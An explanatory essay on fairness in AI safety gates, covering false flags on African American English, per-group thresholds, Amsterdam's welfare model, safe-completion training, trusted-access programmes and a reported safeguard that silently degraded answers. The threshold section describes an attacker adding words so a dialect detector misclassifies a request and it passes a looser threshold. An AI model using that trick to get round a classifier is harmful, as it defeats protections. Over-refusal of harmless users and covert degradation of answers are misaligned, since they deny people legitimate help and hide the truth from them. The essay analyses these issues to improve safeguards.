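In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ like this, an imperfect tool whose high ratings are equally accurate for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates for both.

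Her equation rearranges the formula for the hit rate. With base rate π and detection rate s,

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − hit rate) / hit rate × s

If a gate catches 90% of malicious requests from both groups and 10% of its flags are correct for both (its hit rate), its false positive rate depends on how many of each group's requests are malicious. If 0.1% of group A's are, a million requests include 1,000 malicious ones, of which the gate catches 900. A 10% hit rate then means 8,100 false flags, a false positive rate of about 0.8%. If 0.2% of group B's are, the number of malicious requests, catches and false flags per million all double, and the false positive rate is about 1.6%.

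The provider can equalise any two of the three rates but has to accept a difference in the third. Group A's rates stay the same in each row of this table.

| Rates made equal | Group B's false positive rate | Group B's hit rate | Group B's malicious requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate and detection | 1.6% | 10% | 90% |
| False positives and detection | 0.8% | 18% | 90% |
| False positives and hit rate | 0.8% | 10% | 45% |

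A gate that separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in both groups can produce the second row. Harmless members of A and B then face the same chance of a flag, which is the most direct meaning of equal suspicion. An outcome test would still suggest bias against A, because flags on A are correct less often. In the third row, the gate protects harmless users in B by letting more than half of that group's attackers through.

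This arithmetic applies only when base rates differ, so a provider that cites it to excuse a disparity should have evidence that they do. If AAE speakers and standard English speakers send malicious requests equally often, all three rates can be equal across the two groups, and the gate causes any higher false positive rate for AAE.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

Developers of other detectors already set a separate threshold for each group. *FYC* (2026), on deepfake images, chooses the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate in each group, and calls this a "zero-cost correction". The method requires no retraining, but it gives the two rates equal weight, which would be a poor choice for a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. It also requires the system to know which group each case belongs to.

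Section 1981 protects people of every race, so a threshold that depended on a user's race might be unlawful even if it were meant to correct a disparity. The law is less clear on a threshold based on dialect, though a court might treat dialect as a stand-in for race. The EU's Racial Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures to offset ethnic disadvantage, but a company acting alone may not be able to rely on that.

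A provider could argue that separate thresholds apply the same standard. If the gate doubles scores in AAE, a threshold of 0.1% for standard English and 0.2% for AAE would flag both at the same real risk, while a single threshold would be stricter on AAE speakers. This argument holds only if the provider has measured the doubling accurately, and it doesn't justify a threshold chosen simply to make the totals look even.

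The other difficulty is that attackers can ask an AI model to rewrite their requests in AAE. In this example, a complete rewrite wouldn't help them, because it would double the risk score as well as the threshold. But an attacker might find a few words that make the dialect detector classify the request as AAE without raising the risk score. A request that scored 0.15% would then pass, although the same request in standard English would not. This trick helps attackers more when the correction is larger and the detector is cruder.

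A provider can avoid much of the trouble by using dialect labels only in training and testing. It can collect more AAE examples and compare error rates across dialects, then deploy a gate that applies one threshold to all users without identifying their dialect.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications Amsterdam should investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also decided in advance that fairness meant wrongly flagging the same share of each group.

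Leaving nationality out of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model did not prevent bias. The city first ran the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

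The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave those from Western nationals more weight and those from non-Western nationals less. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. Wrongful flags then became nearly equal for the two groups, but the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the disadvantage for full-time parents increased.

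Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged men more often. Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

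Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a threshold that was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess, but the reversal is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of women and 16.4% of men, an unbiased model would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

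Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned beforehand that balancing the data by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off. Bias continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Before replacing a classifier, an AI provider can run the corrected version on live requests without acting on its flags, compare its results with the old classifier's for several weeks, and switch only if the improvement holds.

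### Narrower rules and the case for strict gates

If a gate blocks harmless requests because its rules cover them, more accurate scores won't help. The best evidence that narrower rules can help is Anthropic's revision of its biology rules, which took several weeks and removed most biology fallbacks in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and professional dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for harmful requests that now get through.

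There are good reasons to narrow such rules slowly. Anthropic's assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Capable attackers also know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so an attacker could claim an exception for vaccine research. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

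The danger of a subject can justify a low flagging threshold for everyone who asks about it, but not flagging the same harmless question more often when it is written in African American English (AAE). Raising the threshold for AAE to remove that difference can let more harmful prompts through, since NSFW-T also caught more harmful prompts in AAE. Better labels and data are therefore worth trying first.

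### Safer answers in place of refusals

Some false flags will remain after any correction, so it also matters what a flag does to the user. OpenAI's 2025 move to judging outputs rather than intent made many of them less costly. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model's reward for a response is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody. The model can raise its reward by offering general guidance or a safe alternative.

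In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the responses from a model trained this way as safe, against 87% for one trained to refuse. They found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the second's in 30%. Unsafe answers about biological risks were also less serious from GPT-5 than from o3. Graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in other ways too.

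The change can reduce disparity by giving favoured users less help. o3 had fully answered the pyrotechnics question in dry technical language, but GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. An engineer and a hobbyist would probably now get more similar answers, but the engineer has lost useful figures. Yuan and colleagues break down their results by the intent of the prompt and the type of harm, so the results don't show whether speakers of different dialects benefited equally.

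*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which steers the model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. That would make false flags easier for users to bear but would not reduce their number.

A clarifying question would often be enough to handle the request about the brother's laptop. The model could ask whether the user wants to reset the password or copy the photos, and whether the brother is there to confirm it. An attacker can lie, so the answers prove little about intent, but they can reveal a harmless task that the first message described badly. Clarifying questions suit requests where a mistake would do limited damage. If the model asked AAE speakers such questions more often than other users, that would still be a disparity, but a much milder one than refusing them more often.

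### Telling users about a flag

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, one of its safeguards identified requests aimed at developing advanced AI models and made Claude's answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry. The company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would be given a reason.

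Anthropic's original argument for an invisible safeguard had some merit. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible one could be narrower and produce very few false positives. But wrongly flagged users would have had no way to know, and might have concluded that the model was bad at their work. Outside researchers could not have counted the flags either, so only Anthropic could have checked whether they were rare and evenly spread across users.

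A notice can tell the user that a cybersecurity classifier stopped the request without revealing the exact rule. This is enough for the user to rephrase the request or complain, and it tells an attacker little that the refusal had not already revealed.

### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes, but only on the cases they see. Hu tested what happens when a model hands people the half of its decisions it is least confident about, which is more than any provider could afford to have people read. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for the open model OLMo-2-7B, which was often highly confident in its wrong decisions.

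This method can also widen a disparity. Surana found that it improved results far more for ordinary comments than for comments mentioning an identity group. If a gate misjudges messages in AAE with high confidence, it will rarely send them to a person. A provider can counter this by reviewing a random sample of flags as well as the uncertain ones.

Appeals let users add facts that the AI system lacked. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they can fail. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of such appeals.

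Meta replies that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the accounts in the story. Even if both figures are right, they are averages, and the error rate could still be higher in one language. An automated appeal can also repeat the original mistake if the system reviewing it has the same weakness. The provider could give appeals against suspensions to a person who reads the user's language and has not seen the gate's score.

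When OpenAI blocks security work that is clearly defensive, it asks the user to contact support with the error message, the request ID and a short description of the task. This is practical for a company with technical staff, but a person who has just had trouble phrasing a question in English is less likely to manage it, so the provider also needs to look for mistakes that nobody reports.

### Who can't pass the checks

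Trusted-access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue are the most direct remedy for professionals, because they loosen restrictions for people whose identity or work the provider has verified. They do little to correct disparities linked to dialect, because someone helping a brother with his laptop would never apply.

OpenAI's requirements for individuals may exclude some people. To join Daybreak Blue, a person must be at least 18, live in a region where the programme is available, have a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. It also removed some approved users after discovering a technical error in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

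Passing may not be enough, because only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, the higher tier, and OpenAI's current rules require it for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Broadly the same requirement applies to the earlier Astra, except for Blue users who work within an organisation approved for Red. An independent penetration tester therefore can't apply for the kind of access that let Astra complete most exploit-writing tasks in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which probably favours established firms over newcomers.

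Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes similar programmes for life sciences researchers and security teams. In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it vetted exempt users by hand, reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. A university laboratory could meet such conditions more easily than a retired virologist, a self-taught security researcher or a new company in a country whose records are hard to check.

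Much of this strictness is reasonable, because an account with relaxed safeguards is worth stealing and a physical key makes theft harder. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. But a provider could meet the same security aims in other ways. It could lend keys to applicants who cannot afford them, accept a university or professional body as a guarantor, or let an unaffiliated researcher work on a monitored system that contains only approved targets. It could also publish approval rates by country and type of applicant, which would show whether the programme had moved the disparity from the safeguards to the application process.
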